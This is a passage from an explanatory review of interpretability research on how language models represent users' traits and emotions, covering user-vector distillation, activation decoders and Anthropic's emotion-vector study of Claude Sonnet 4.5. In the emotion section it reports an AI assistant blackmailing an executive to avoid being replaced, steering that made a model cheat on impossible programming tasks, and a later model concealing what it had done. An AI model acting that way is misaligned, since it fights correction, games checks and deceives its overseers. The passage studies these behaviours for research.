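A copy of the model must then give the same answers without having seen the conversation. Let *h* be an activation that the conversation produced in the original model at one chosen layer. BSD learns two matrices, *A* and *B*, and keeps the model's weights frozen. *A* turns *h* into 128 numbers, the user vector *v = Ah*. *B* turns the user vector back into a full-length activation, *Bv*, which the researchers insert into the copy while it answers the questionnaire. All the copy's information about the user comes through the user vector.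 In Llama-3.1-8B, *h* has 4,096 numbers, so the user vector is 32 times shorter.

Training adjusts *A* and *B* to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of answers, which BSD measures by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives answer *c* the probability *p(c)* and the copy gives it *q(c)*, the usual form is

D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p(c)* · ln( *p(c)* / *q(c)* ),

with the sum running over all the answers. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. Suppose the original gives 0.9 to "good-faith" and 0.1 to "abusive". A copy that knows nothing and answers 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Answering 0.8 and 0.2 reduces it to 0.04. But a copy that is too confident and answers 0.99 and 0.01 is back up to 0.14, so the user vector has to carry the original's uncertainty as well as its best guess.

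The team applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 58,000 conversations. The ordinary ones come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so they don't have the main problem of the role-played data. Simple wording cues could still explain part of any score. For example, a model may infer anger from swear words, which Garg's word-count classifiers could also detect.

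The models' answers are only moderately stable. On average, 72–78% of the versions of a question get the majority answer, depending on the model. Four coin flips match their own majority 69% of the time on average, so for an attribute with two values, a figure in the seventies would be hard to distinguish from guessing. Intent has two values and reaches 92–95% in every model, so the questions do bring out something consistent for that attribute.

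### What steering the vector changes

Compressing the activations into a user vector loses little information about the user, since linear probes recover the model's answers from the vector almost as well as from the full activation. The scores below are macro-F1, which is F1 averaged over each attribute's possible values. Random guessing would score 0.34.

To steer an attribute such as stress, the researchers average the user vectors from conversations in which the model infers a stressed user, then subtract the average for neutral users. They write this difference into the network through *B* and count how often the model's answer switches to the target value. For comparison, they also steer with differences between full activations and with random directions of the same size.

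| Model | Reading from the user vector | Reading from the full activation | Answers flipped by the user vector | Flipped by full activations | Flipped by random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector flips more answers than random directions do in all three models, but the difference is by far the clearest in Llama. In Qwen, the user vector flips about half of the answers, compared with about a quarter for random directions.

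The comparison with full activations is fair in that the researchers chose the layer where full activations were easiest to read and steer. It is less fair in that *B* was trained to produce the right answers to this questionnaire, while the differences between full activations were not. The 128 numbers depend on this training, because they need a map that reflects where the network is sensitive. When Holmov and colleagues kept the user vectors unchanged but replaced *B* with a random matrix of the same shape, the trained *B* did better in 85 of 86 comparisons in Llama.

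Steering one attribute in Llama also changed 37% of the answers about attributes that the researchers were not targeting. Some of these changes may be sensible inferences, because a good theory of people would not treat the 13 attributes as independent. Someone with a high income, for example, is more likely to have gone to university. Other changes may come from the strength of the steering, since the researchers chose the strength that produced the most flips while keeping the model able to answer. Which answers changed matters more than how many did. If steering income changed the guess about the user's mood, that would be harder to defend as an inference than a change in the guess about education.

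The model barely separates some attributes. The directions from adversarial to benign, from sceptical to trusting, from low to high tolerance of errors, and from hostile to conversational have a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 with one another. Random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. The questionnaire treats these as four traits, but the network seems to have a single scale from difficult users to easy-going ones. The intent that the model infers also affects whether it refuses a request. These results fit a user model that sorts people into a few practical types. But hostile users write hostile text, so the scale might represent the tone of the conversation rather than the person.

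### Declared traits and natural conversations

Many experiments tell the model about a user in a scripted sentence. To test whether this produces the same representation as an ordinary conversation, Holmov and colleagues built 15,000 messages that open with a statement such as "I don't have much money" and then ask for something unrelated. In Llama, probes trained on these messages scored 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations, not far above the 0.34 expected from guessing. In Qwen and OLMo, scores fell from 0.98 to about 0.4. The team concludes that explicit cues can induce representations quite different from those that arise naturally.

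The reverse test suggests that declared and inferred traits have related representations. Probes trained on Llama's activations in natural conversations scored 0.70 on other natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit messages, where they should have failed if the representations were unrelated. Transfer was weaker in Qwen, at 0.58, and in OLMo, at 0.65, but still well above guessing. It seems more likely that the probes trained on explicit messages learned to recognise particular sentences. The data set has only four phrasings for each value, and the test set has new tasks but no new phrasings. A probe could therefore score 0.99 just by detecting the phrase "much money".

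This is a warning about how to train probes, but declared and inferred traits may still share a representation. *Reading Between the Prompts* provides some evidence that they do. Its probes were trained only on explicit introductions. The researchers then simulated users who said nothing about their identity but asked about items that people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of conversations in which the probe classified the user as Asian rose from 7.4% to 98.8%. Even when users had stated their gender, the probe on Llama assigned them the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time if their interests were stereotypical of another gender.

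When asked directly about the user's demographics, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Yet when a simulated user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. The story is better evidence than the probe reading that the model made an inference about the user, because the request refers to the user's own culture. But a model could also have produced the story by simply continuing the conversation's theme.

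How the researcher conveys a user's traits to a model also affects the results of behavioural studies. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying the same traits to seven models. The cues had broadly similar effects, but they differed enough to change conclusions about bias. BSD avoids having to pick one cue by using natural conversations, but this gives up control over what else the conversations contain.

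### The person or the topic

Matched conversations restore some of that control. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) uses them in the most detailed attempt so far to locate implicit personalization. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines this as inferring a user's background from implicit cues and tailoring the response to it. For the 2026 study, GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations with the same structure. One version contained cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, and the other had neutral remarks in their place. Both ended with a request for five film recommendations. Yan, Wu and Le subtracted the activations of the neutral version from those of the cued one, at the layers that mattered most for the response.

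The size of this difference predicted how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. This links the internal signal to behaviour but doesn't show that the signal is a belief about the user. A conversation about Kwanzaa will change both the activations and the recommended films even in a network that only tracks topics. Yan and colleagues say their design can't separate beliefs about the user from topic tracking.

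Another of their results suggests that most of what the cues changed was specific to what each user had talked about. They examined conversations with two kinds of cue, such as race and gender, and tried to rebuild the combined difference from the differences that each kind produced alone. They scored the fit as 1 minus the length of the remainder divided by the length of the original difference. The average fit was 0.65 with single-cue differences from the same scenario, but fell to about 0.1 with differences from another scenario with the same demographic cues. If the cues had put the network into a common state for, say, young women, differences from one scenario should have worked reasonably well in another.

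There was a smaller common component, and it affected behaviour. The researchers averaged the differences over many scenarios and removed the resulting direction while the model wrote its recommendations. In the clearest case, on Mistral-7B, this lowered the share of films that matched gender stereotypes by 16.9 percentage points, or a little under one film per list of five. It left racially stereotyped recommendations almost unchanged, as we would expect if gender and race had separate entries in a user model. But removing a direction significantly reduced the targeted stereotypes in only seven of 18 settings, and the other kind of stereotype stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. On Qwen3-8B, trying to remove race reduced stereotypes about age almost as much as stereotypes about race.

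The strength of the intervention also makes the results harder to interpret. Some of the largest effects came at a setting of 5, though a setting of 1 would exactly delete a conversation's component along the race direction. At 5, a component of size *c* becomes *c* − 5*c* = −4*c*. The component is then reversed and four times its original size, so the effect could be larger than anything the original component caused.

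### Decoders that answer questions about the user

BSD can only find what its questionnaire covers. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, describes a more flexible reader. It is a second language model, a decoder, trained to answer ordinary questions about activations from the model under study. The technique comes from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of placeholder question marks followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The researchers overwrite the activations at the placeholders with those from the conversation.

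They also define the model's belief differently from BSD, by what the model assumes about the user when it helps them rather than what it says when asked about them. If a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. This "revealed belief" is closer to what we want from a user model, because by definition it has affected the output.

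The training data began with 80 attributes, each with three to 20 values. For each value, a language model wrote system prompts that disclosed it, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", and questions whose answers should depend on it. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's reply showed that it had used the information. This left 78,964 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 for Llama-3.1-70B. The decoder saw activations from the user's message but none from the system prompt, so it had to find the trait in what the network had carried into the activations over a question like "How many calories should I be eating per day?"

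On real conversations from PRISM, the decoder for the 8B model identified people's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. In 73% of cases, the decoder agreed with the gender the model had inferred, as revealed by the model's own writing. It predicted that inferred gender better than a linear probe trained on people's actual gender. So the decoder's output matches the model's inferences, including mistaken ones, more closely than it matches people's actual gender. For less sensitive traits, asking the model directly often worked about as well as the decoder.

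When asked directly about the user's gender, the 70B model was right 26% of the time on open questions and 6% on multiple choice, while the decoder was right 47% of the time. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that asking may become less reliable as models get more capable. But guessing between two genders would score roughly as well as the decoder, so the gap is better evidence that the 70B model was unwilling to answer than that the decoder reads it well.

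The most demanding test used circuit tracing to find which neurons led the 8B model to fill in a country when a user asked for a Wikipedia-style summary of themselves. The researchers found 14 influential neurons for France, 26 for India and eight for South Korea. They then took messages from users who seemed to come from elsewhere, such as one who can't start the day without kimchi stew, and amplified the France neurons. The model's summaries shifted towards France, and so did the decoder's answers, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions. The decoder must therefore be sensitive to something the model uses.

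It is less clear whether that something belongs to a user model. The researchers selected neurons for their effect on the probability of the first token of the country's name, so the France neurons may promote the word "France" regardless of whose country is in question. If they also made the model more likely to place a user's pen pal or a famous painter in France, they would encode general knowledge about a country that the model also applies to users. The model would then be using the same neurons for users and other people, and possibly for general computation. The experiment did not test this because it covered only the user.

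The researchers also used the decoder to edit activations, changing them step by step until the decoder gave a different answer about the user. When the decoder read only one middle layer, its answer changed readily but the model's behaviour often didn't. Reliable control required reading and changing all the layers together. BSD does change questionnaire answers from a single layer, perhaps because its write map is specially trained or because it is tested on a questionnaire rather than free writing. A state that can be read from a single layer therefore need not be the whole state that the model uses. Choi and colleagues caution that a trait may not have a well-defined "true" internal representation.

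A successor, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), partly tests whether users need a separate kind of representation. The system passes all information through a short list of active concepts, which it learns from large amounts of unstructured data before being fine-tuned to answer questions. It still recovers users' traits accurately. If concepts from general text are enough to describe users, that favours shared representations, though fine-tuning may have taught the decoder to find patterns specific to users.

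### Similar users in three models

Holmov and colleagues also compared the user vectors of their three models. The 128 numbers of one model don't correspond to those of another, so they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the models arrange the same set of conversations. If Llama places the user of one conversation close to a second user and far from a third, CKA measures how far Qwen does the same. Let the rows of *X* and *Y* be the two models' vectors for the same conversations, after subtracting each model's average vector. In its linear form,

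CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated and rescaled version of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The mean over the three pairs of models was 0.75, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

The vectors were similar enough to translate between models. In conversations where two models' answers about the user differed, the team rotated the first model's vector into the second model's space. A probe in the second model then recovered the first model's answer 53–54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

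This regularity does not by itself show that models represent users separately, because every model read the same conversations and answered the same questionnaire, and they probably learned from much of the same text. Vectors that summarised topic and tone would also look similar across models. Comparing the user vectors with ones trained on questions about the subject matter would show whether models agree more about users than about subject matter.

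Most user vectors are similar before the researchers subtract the average, with a typical one having a cosine of around 0.9 with the average vector. They interpret this average as the default user. The probes classify that user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, but only "benign" with high confidence (0.98). Such a default may explain why it is hard to make a model forget what it has inferred. When *Reading Between the Prompts* steered models towards a "no information" class, the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

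### A user or a person in general

The best case for a separate user model rests on three findings together: a short vector preserves nearly everything the model will answer about the user, editing it changes those answers much more than editing the raw activations does, and the effects extend beyond the questionnaire. The reading map must also be somewhat selective. If a cheerful user asks for a scene with a furious king, the original model should answer that the user is cheerful, and the vector has to encode that answer rather than the king's mood. The more often natural conversations contain such conflicts, the more *A* has to learn to distinguish the user's traits from those of others.

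But compactness is almost guaranteed. A distribution over *K* answers has *K* − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1. With 13 attributes and 44 values, the questionnaire has 44 − 13 = 31 free numbers, and the vector can hold 128. Training with a narrow channel will produce a compact state if the network has the information, even if the network normally spreads it over many places and uses it for many purposes. Researchers could presumably distil a compact vector for 13 questions about the weather in a novel, but that would not show that the network has a separate weather module.

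The training also doesn't favour written vectors that specify whose traits they contain. The copy isn't given the conversation, and every question is about "this user". A vector that encoded only "angry, wealthy, sceptical" would work just as well as one that also attributed those traits to the user, because the question already identifies whose they are.

Holmov and colleagues found that editing the user vector, which was learned from questions about users, can also change the protagonist of a story the language model writes. This suggests that the vector may be a general representation of a person, shared across people and applied to whoever is relevant at the time. But a separate user model could produce the same change if the language model chose a protagonist who resembles the user, as a considerate writer might. That explanation would be less plausible if the edit altered a character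 whose traits the story had already established, or affected the villain as much as the hero.

Some independent evidence supports general representations of character. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) derived directions for personality traits from first-person answers to invented scenarios, then applied them to quoted lines from 256 fictional characters who weren't used to derive them. The resulting profiles correlated with existing personality ratings of the characters, with a median correlation of 0.40 for the more clearly defined traits. So the same directions work for quite different kinds of speaker. However, famous lines may identify the speaker, so the network could partly be recalling the character's reputation. The test also didn't include users.

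As with age, the obvious missing control is a third person. In a talk about reading users' traits from activations, Viegas (2024) used the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" to ask whether a probe captures the attributes of users or only of their words. Testing the probe on "My colleague owns a Rolls-Royce" would help to answer this. BSD also makes a further test possible, which Holmov and colleagues do not report. Researchers could take conversations in which a user mentions a colleague, write in the change from low to high income, and ask the same questions about both people.

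If only the answers about the user changed, the edit would be specific to the user's role. If the answers also described the colleague as wealthier, either the vector would encode traits without specifying whose they are, or the network would be using one representation for both people. A question about a restaurant's prices could replace the one about a building's age. The conversation should state the colleague's income, because a model might reasonably guess that wealthy people have wealthy colleagues.

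The same method could also test directly for a common format. Researchers would train a second pair of matrices on questions about the colleague. They would then rotate the user's vector, as in the comparison between models, because the two vectors might use different coordinates, and write it through the colleague's matrix *B*. If the colleague took on the user's traits about as often as ordinary steering succeeds, the network would have little need for a representation reserved for users.

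## The emotions of user and assistant in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The experiments on age, gender and income lacked a second person whose traits differ from the user's. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, included one in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They generated conversations in which the human and the assistant feel different things, then examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents each one's emotions. The model seems to have one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for the other party's. Both sets work the same way whether the speaker is the human or the assistant.

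### Emotion vectors from stories

An emotion vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to one emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion in other ways. For example, one desperate character refreshes his bank account every hour as if the numbers might change.

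The researchers ran the stories through the same model and averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If *m*ₑ is the average for all stories about emotion *e*, and *m* is the average across all emotions, the vector is

*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the style of short fiction. To reduce other confounds, the team also removed the directions that explain half of the variance in a set of neutral conversations. A vector is active at a token if the activation there points in the vector's direction. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

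The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking Tylenol and asks for advice, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level, though only the number in the message changes.

The emotion vectors, which come from stories about invented people, also affect what the assistant does. In one test, the model plays Alex, a company's email assistant, who learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, the "desperate" vector is active when the model reads the executive's plea to keep the affair quiet and again when Alex reasons about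 its own replacement, so the model uses the same vector for a third party and for the assistant within a single text.

### The user's mood and the assistant's reply

When the "sad" vector is active on a sad user's message, it could reflect the user's mood or the sympathetic reply the network is preparing. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages whose mood should differ from the mood of a good reply. In one, a user who hasn't slept for 24 hours cheerfully plans to drive through the night to save on a hotel.

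The researchers compared how active the emotion vectors were at the last full stop of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The correlation was only 0.11. The "loving" vector was substantially more active at the colon for all eight messages, which fits the idea that the network is preparing a caring reply.

The model then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply. Activity at the colon correlated with average activity during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. The network has therefore largely shifted to representing the emotion of the reply before the assistant writes its first word.

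These three correlations probably don't describe exactly the same data. If the first is 0.11 and the second is 0.87, the third can be at most

0.11 × 0.87 + √(1 − 0.11²) × √(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.59.

The reported value is right at this limit, which would mean that the message and the colon together predict the reply almost perfectly. It seems more likely that the two analyses used differently selected or scaled values. Eight prompts are also a small sample, but the large gap between 0.87 and 0.59 is still good evidence that the colon reflects the coming reply.

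The vectors are harder to interpret during the user's message. In another test, a user writes that they feel really great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active on the user's words at this dose than at 1,000 mg, although the user is happy in both versions. If the vector tracked the user's mood, the dose should not affect it. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the vectors track the "operative" emotion, the one most relevant to interpreting the current text and predicting what follows. That is often the speaker's emotion, but it can also be the fear that the situation warrants.

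### Whose emotion, on whose turn

The central experiment uses dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them on the same 100 topics as the stories, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. The dialogues were then put into the usual chat format.

Because the two emotions vary independently, averaging can separate them. Suppose that an activation on one of the human's turns is roughly a sum,

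*x* = *c* + *s*(human's emotion) + *o*(assistant's emotion),

where *c* is common to all dialogues. Averaging over every dialogue with a frightened human leaves *c*, plus *s*(afraid), plus the average of *o* over all the emotions the assistant might have. Only *s*(afraid) depends on the human's fear, so subtracting the average across the human's emotions removes the rest. Grouping the same activations by the assistant's emotion isolates *o* instead. Doing both on the assistant's turns as well gives four vectors for each emotion:

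| | On the human's turns | On the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vector for a frightened human on the human's turns is very similar to the vector for a frightened assistant on the assistant's turns. The two vectors for the fear of whoever isn't speaking are also very similar to each other. But vectors for the speaker and vectors for the other party are nearly perpendicular, even when both concern the same person's fear. If the network kept separate records for the human and the assistant, the two vectors for each one's fear should match, because "the human is afraid" is the same fact whoever is speaking.

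The diagonal matches are more informative because unrelated directions in a large network are nearly perpendicular anyway. The original story vectors are closer to the present-speaker set than to the other-speaker set.

The two sets nevertheless have much the same internal geometry. To see how this can happen, suppose the present-speaker vectors for "happy" and "excited" are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), and the other-speaker vectors are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). The cosine between "happy" and "excited" is 0.8 within each set, even though every vector in one set is perpendicular to every vector in the other. The researchers compared the full 171-by-171 tables of cosines and found highly consistent arrangements across the present-speaker, other-speaker and story vectors.

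They then checked whether the labels "Human" and "Assistant" mattered by replacing them with "Person 1" and "Person 2". In one version, the model read the bare transcript. In another, the dialogue was a story that the assistant told at a user's request. Both versions produced vectors very similar to the originals. The story version also shows that the vectors depend on which character is speaking at that point in the text, even when the assistant writes every line.

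These results count strongly against a module reserved for users, at least for emotions. The network sorts emotional information by conversational role, and it uses the same vectors for users as for fictional people, as we would expect if the machinery were shared across people. It also uses these vectors for the assistant, so the representation is shared between self and other too.

The method could still miss some special treatment of the user, though, because subtracting the average across emotions removes anything that stays constant whatever the speaker feels. For example, a network could combine a shared vector for fear with a separate marker for "this is the user", and the four-way comparison would miss the marker. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that their probes may have missed representations specific to the assistant.

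### What the other-speaker vectors contain

A vector for "the other speaker is angry" could represent the other speaker's anger or the response that anger calls for. Sofroniew and colleagues investigated this by steering the model as it answered the message "Hi, Claude." Steering with the present-speaker "afraid" vector made the assistant say that it didn't know what to do and needed help. The other-speaker "afraid" vector made it offer reassurance, beginning with "You're safe." The other-speaker "angry" vector made it apologize.

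This is the best evidence that the assistant uses the other-speaker vectors when it responds to someone's emotion. But the paper includes only one completion per vector, and some are hard to interpret. With the other-speaker "guilty" vector, for example, the assistant begins to describe what looks like a text adventure game.

The similarities between the vectors support the same conclusion. The present-speaker vectors closest to the vector for an angry other speaker are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. For a frightened other speaker, the closest is "valiant", but "paranoid" and "afraid" are also close, so the vector may represent some of the other person's fear as well as a protective response. These overlaps are modest, since a cosine of 0.36 means that "sorry" accounts for about 13% of the other-speaker vector's squared length (0.36² ≈ 0.13).

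More broadly, the study found that high-arousal (intense) emotions in one speaker tend to go with low-arousal emotions in the other (r = −0.47), as if one party calms the other down or cheers them up. It found no such pattern for valence, how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is (r = 0.07).

The way Claude wrote the dialogues might explain some of this. Claude may write a more convincing reply to an angry person when the assistant's assigned emotion is guilt than when it is glee, or it may slip an apology into a reply that was supposed to sound gleeful. Either way, an average of the assistant's turns over dialogues with an angry human would include apologetic language. Researchers could check by giving the assistant the same sentence after an angry message and after a calm one, then testing whether the other-speaker vector still differs. If it did, the network would be carrying information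 about the other person that doesn't depend on how the assistant responds.

### Looking for a lasting mood

A person who gets bad news usually stays sad while talking about something else, so if a network had an entry for each person's mood, we might expect it to stay active throughout the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a representation using dialogues that began by describing how a character felt. The character then showed the emotion, hid it, talked about a neutral topic, wrote a story about people with different feelings, or discussed someone else's emotions.

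A classifier had to identify the character's emotion from 15 options, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. It reached 71–83% accuracy in four of the five situations but only 39% on neutral topics. The 39% is probably the most informative result, because the researchers made the neutral dialogues by attaching new introductions to existing ones. In the other situations, a model wrote the character's words knowing the true emotion, so it could have left clues in them.

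Even 39% is far above chance, but the introduction states the emotion, and later tokens could carry some of that information without there being a lasting mood. The classifier also didn't generalise to ordinary documents. It responded to them only weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The team suspects it had learned quirks of its training data.

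The search also found "emotion deflection" vectors, which are active when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express. Steering with the sadness vector made David, an invented man whose grandmother had just died, say he was fine. The anger vector is active on the assistant's turns when users insult it and it answers calmly. Steering with these vectors had little effect on blackmail, which suggests that they don't represent hidden feelings, since a vector for suppressed anger should have had a larger effect.

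The network seems to look up a person's mood when it becomes relevant, rather than keeping it active. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" refers back to a calm friend, the vector for "calm" rises in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays low. The early layers show little of this pattern, since "her" has no emotional content of its own.

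The network can do this through attention, so a user's mood may still be available to it when a researcher's probe doesn't find the mood at a particular token. The passages also extend the result to third parties, whose emotions the network represents with the same vectors it uses for speakers. The experiment doesn't show how the network finds the right person, and the network might use the same procedure to find which object is in which box.

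### Emotions, situations and word meanings

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the emotion vectors may mainly reflect the situation a character is in. A story about a desperate character, for example, is usually also about someone running out of options. On this view, the network represents how constrained an agent is or whether anyone is watching, and the emotion vectors capture only the part of this representation that people tend to describe in emotional terms.

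Some of Peiris's evidence comes from programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more, in at least one case without any sign of emotion in its writing. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, more desperation should have produced visibly desperate text. This isn't convincing, because a desperate person can write tidy, unemotional code while cheating. The example of the Tylenol user who feels great supports her case better, since the "terrified" vector there reflects the danger rather than anything the user feels.

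Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which find recurring patterns in the activations without starting from a list of emotions. If patterns related to concealment are active while the emotion vectors do not change, something those vectors do not capture drives the behaviour.

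That would be a problem for catching dangerous behaviour by monitoring emotion vectors, but it would matter less for how the model represents users. If "an agent with no options left" applies equally to users, characters and the assistant, it is as much a shared representation as "desperate". The two-speaker dialogues also limit the objection. Both speakers discuss the same topic while their emotions vary independently, so the vectors can't encode only the topic, though they could encode each speaker's position in the situation.

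The matching geometry of the two sets is weaker evidence of shared machinery than it first appears. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories and ran them through a model that hadn't been trained as an assistant. The emotions were arranged much as they are in Claude, but much of that arrangement was already present in the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a network assigns to tokens before it processes any context. Any two sets of vectors for the same 171 emotions may therefore have similar geometry, whether or not the same machinery produces them. This problem doesn't affect the diagonal matches, which compare the directions themselves.

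*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that the first main axis of emotion vectors also tracks valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, in two other open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. Emotion vectors are therefore unlikely to be unique to Claude, but a model can organize emotions by valence without separating them by speaker.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes a different criticism, questioning whether the assistant has emotions in any useful sense. It argues that human emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors only modulate its output. If so, the simulation account is weaker, because to simulate an angry user the assistant would need an anger process of its own to run on the user's behalf. A concept of anger that the network applies to everyone, including the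 assistant, is closer to shared knowledge about anger.

### "I", "you" and pain

The difference between present and other speaker resembles grammatical person. "I" refers to whoever is speaking and "you" to whoever they address, so the people these words refer to switch when the speaker changes. If a user writes "I'm worried about Tuesday" and the assistant replies "You have another day", both "I" and "you" refer to the user. *Grammatical Person Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a project to test whether models encode the difference between "I" and "you" along a linear direction, and how intervening on it affects their output, but its abstract gives no results.

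A direction like that could not by itself turn present-speaker emotions into other-speaker emotions. Adding the same vector *g* to "happy" and "sad" leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(*s*(happy) + *g*) − (*s*(sad) + *g*) = *s*(happy) − *s*(sad).

In Claude, the corresponding difference in the other-speaker set is nearly perpendicular. The network would have to use something closer to a rotation to get one set from the other, or compute the two sets separately.

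Research on pain suggests that models may represent the assistant differently from the user after all. *The Pain Axis* (2026), by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, describes a direction for pain in 25 models. Scenarios in which someone harms the model scored 0.43 standard deviations above the average of all scenarios on this direction. Scenarios about a suffering user scored 0.60 standard deviations below the average, lower than neutral ones. Harm to the model scored higher than user suffering in every model.

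This result could reflect a representation that responds more strongly to the assistant's pain than to the user's, or a direction for the pain of whoever speaks next, assistant or not. The scenarios differ in wording, and the injured party speaks next after an insult to the assistant but not after a user describes their own pain. Repeating the test with Person 1 and Person 2 would distinguish the two explanations.

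To control for wording, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) aimed the same 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker and the user. Neutral requests in the same three settings were the baseline. In Qwen2.5-32B, harm to the assistant registered most strongly of the three in 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones. The same was true in six of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and three of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. By the last layer, harm to the coworker or the user registered more strongly in all three models.

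Ferrara also derived pain directions separately from first-person and third-person sentences. The cosines between the two directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, which indicates a large shared component. But first-person pain sentences moved activations about twice as far along the first-person direction as third-person ones did. These results suggest that models may not treat everyone the same for every kind of state or at every layer. They don't contradict the findings about Claude, which involve different models and don't cover pain.

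### One mechanism or two

Sofroniew and colleagues show that the user and the assistant share emotion vectors, which makes it more plausible that the model uses the same circuits for itself and others, but they don't test this. One circuit could use the vectors for both the present speaker and the other speaker, even though they are perpendicular. The present-speaker vectors, which match for user and assistant, could also feed two separate circuits, one that sets the tone of the assistant's replies and another that predicts what an angry user will write next.

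One of Ferrara's experiments comes closer to testing this. While steering a model, Ferrara asked it either to report its own state or to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. Under strong steering towards pain, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and 38.3% of judgements about the passage, as we would expect if steering acted on machinery shared by both tasks. But under strong steering towards fear, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of self-reports and 7.5% of judgements about the passage. Steering this strong also made many answers unusable as written, so another model had to label them. At a lower strength, Llama mostly reported that nothing had changed. Ferrara concludes that the comparison under strong steering has little power to distinguish a genuine self-report from a general effect on the model's writing.

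Selective ablation would be a better test. Researchers could disable the components that read the present-speaker "angry" vector on the assistant's turns, then check whether the model can still continue an angry user's message and an angry character's speech. If both abilities suffered along with the assistant's own expressions of anger, while neutral writing remained normal, the model would be using the same mechanism for the assistant and for others. If only the assistant's expressions suffered, the model would be representing the speaker's anger with the same vector whoever is speaking, but using separate components to act on it. Disabling the components that read the other-speaker vectors would show whether responding to someone's anger depends on the same machinery as expressing it.

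Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so a follow-up would naturally start with an open-weight model. It would also help to use dialogues written by people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues for the original experiment, and some of the symmetry between human and assistant could arise because it tends to write both parts the same way. Dialogues in which people argue with a real customer-service agent might show less symmetry.

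## How models track what characters in a story believe

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads about two people in different moods, it matches each mood to the right person, but the experiments on its emotion vectors didn't show how. Researchers have traced almost step by step how other models match beliefs to characters. They used short stories because an experimenter can control exactly what each character has seen.

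### A story about a bottle and a cup

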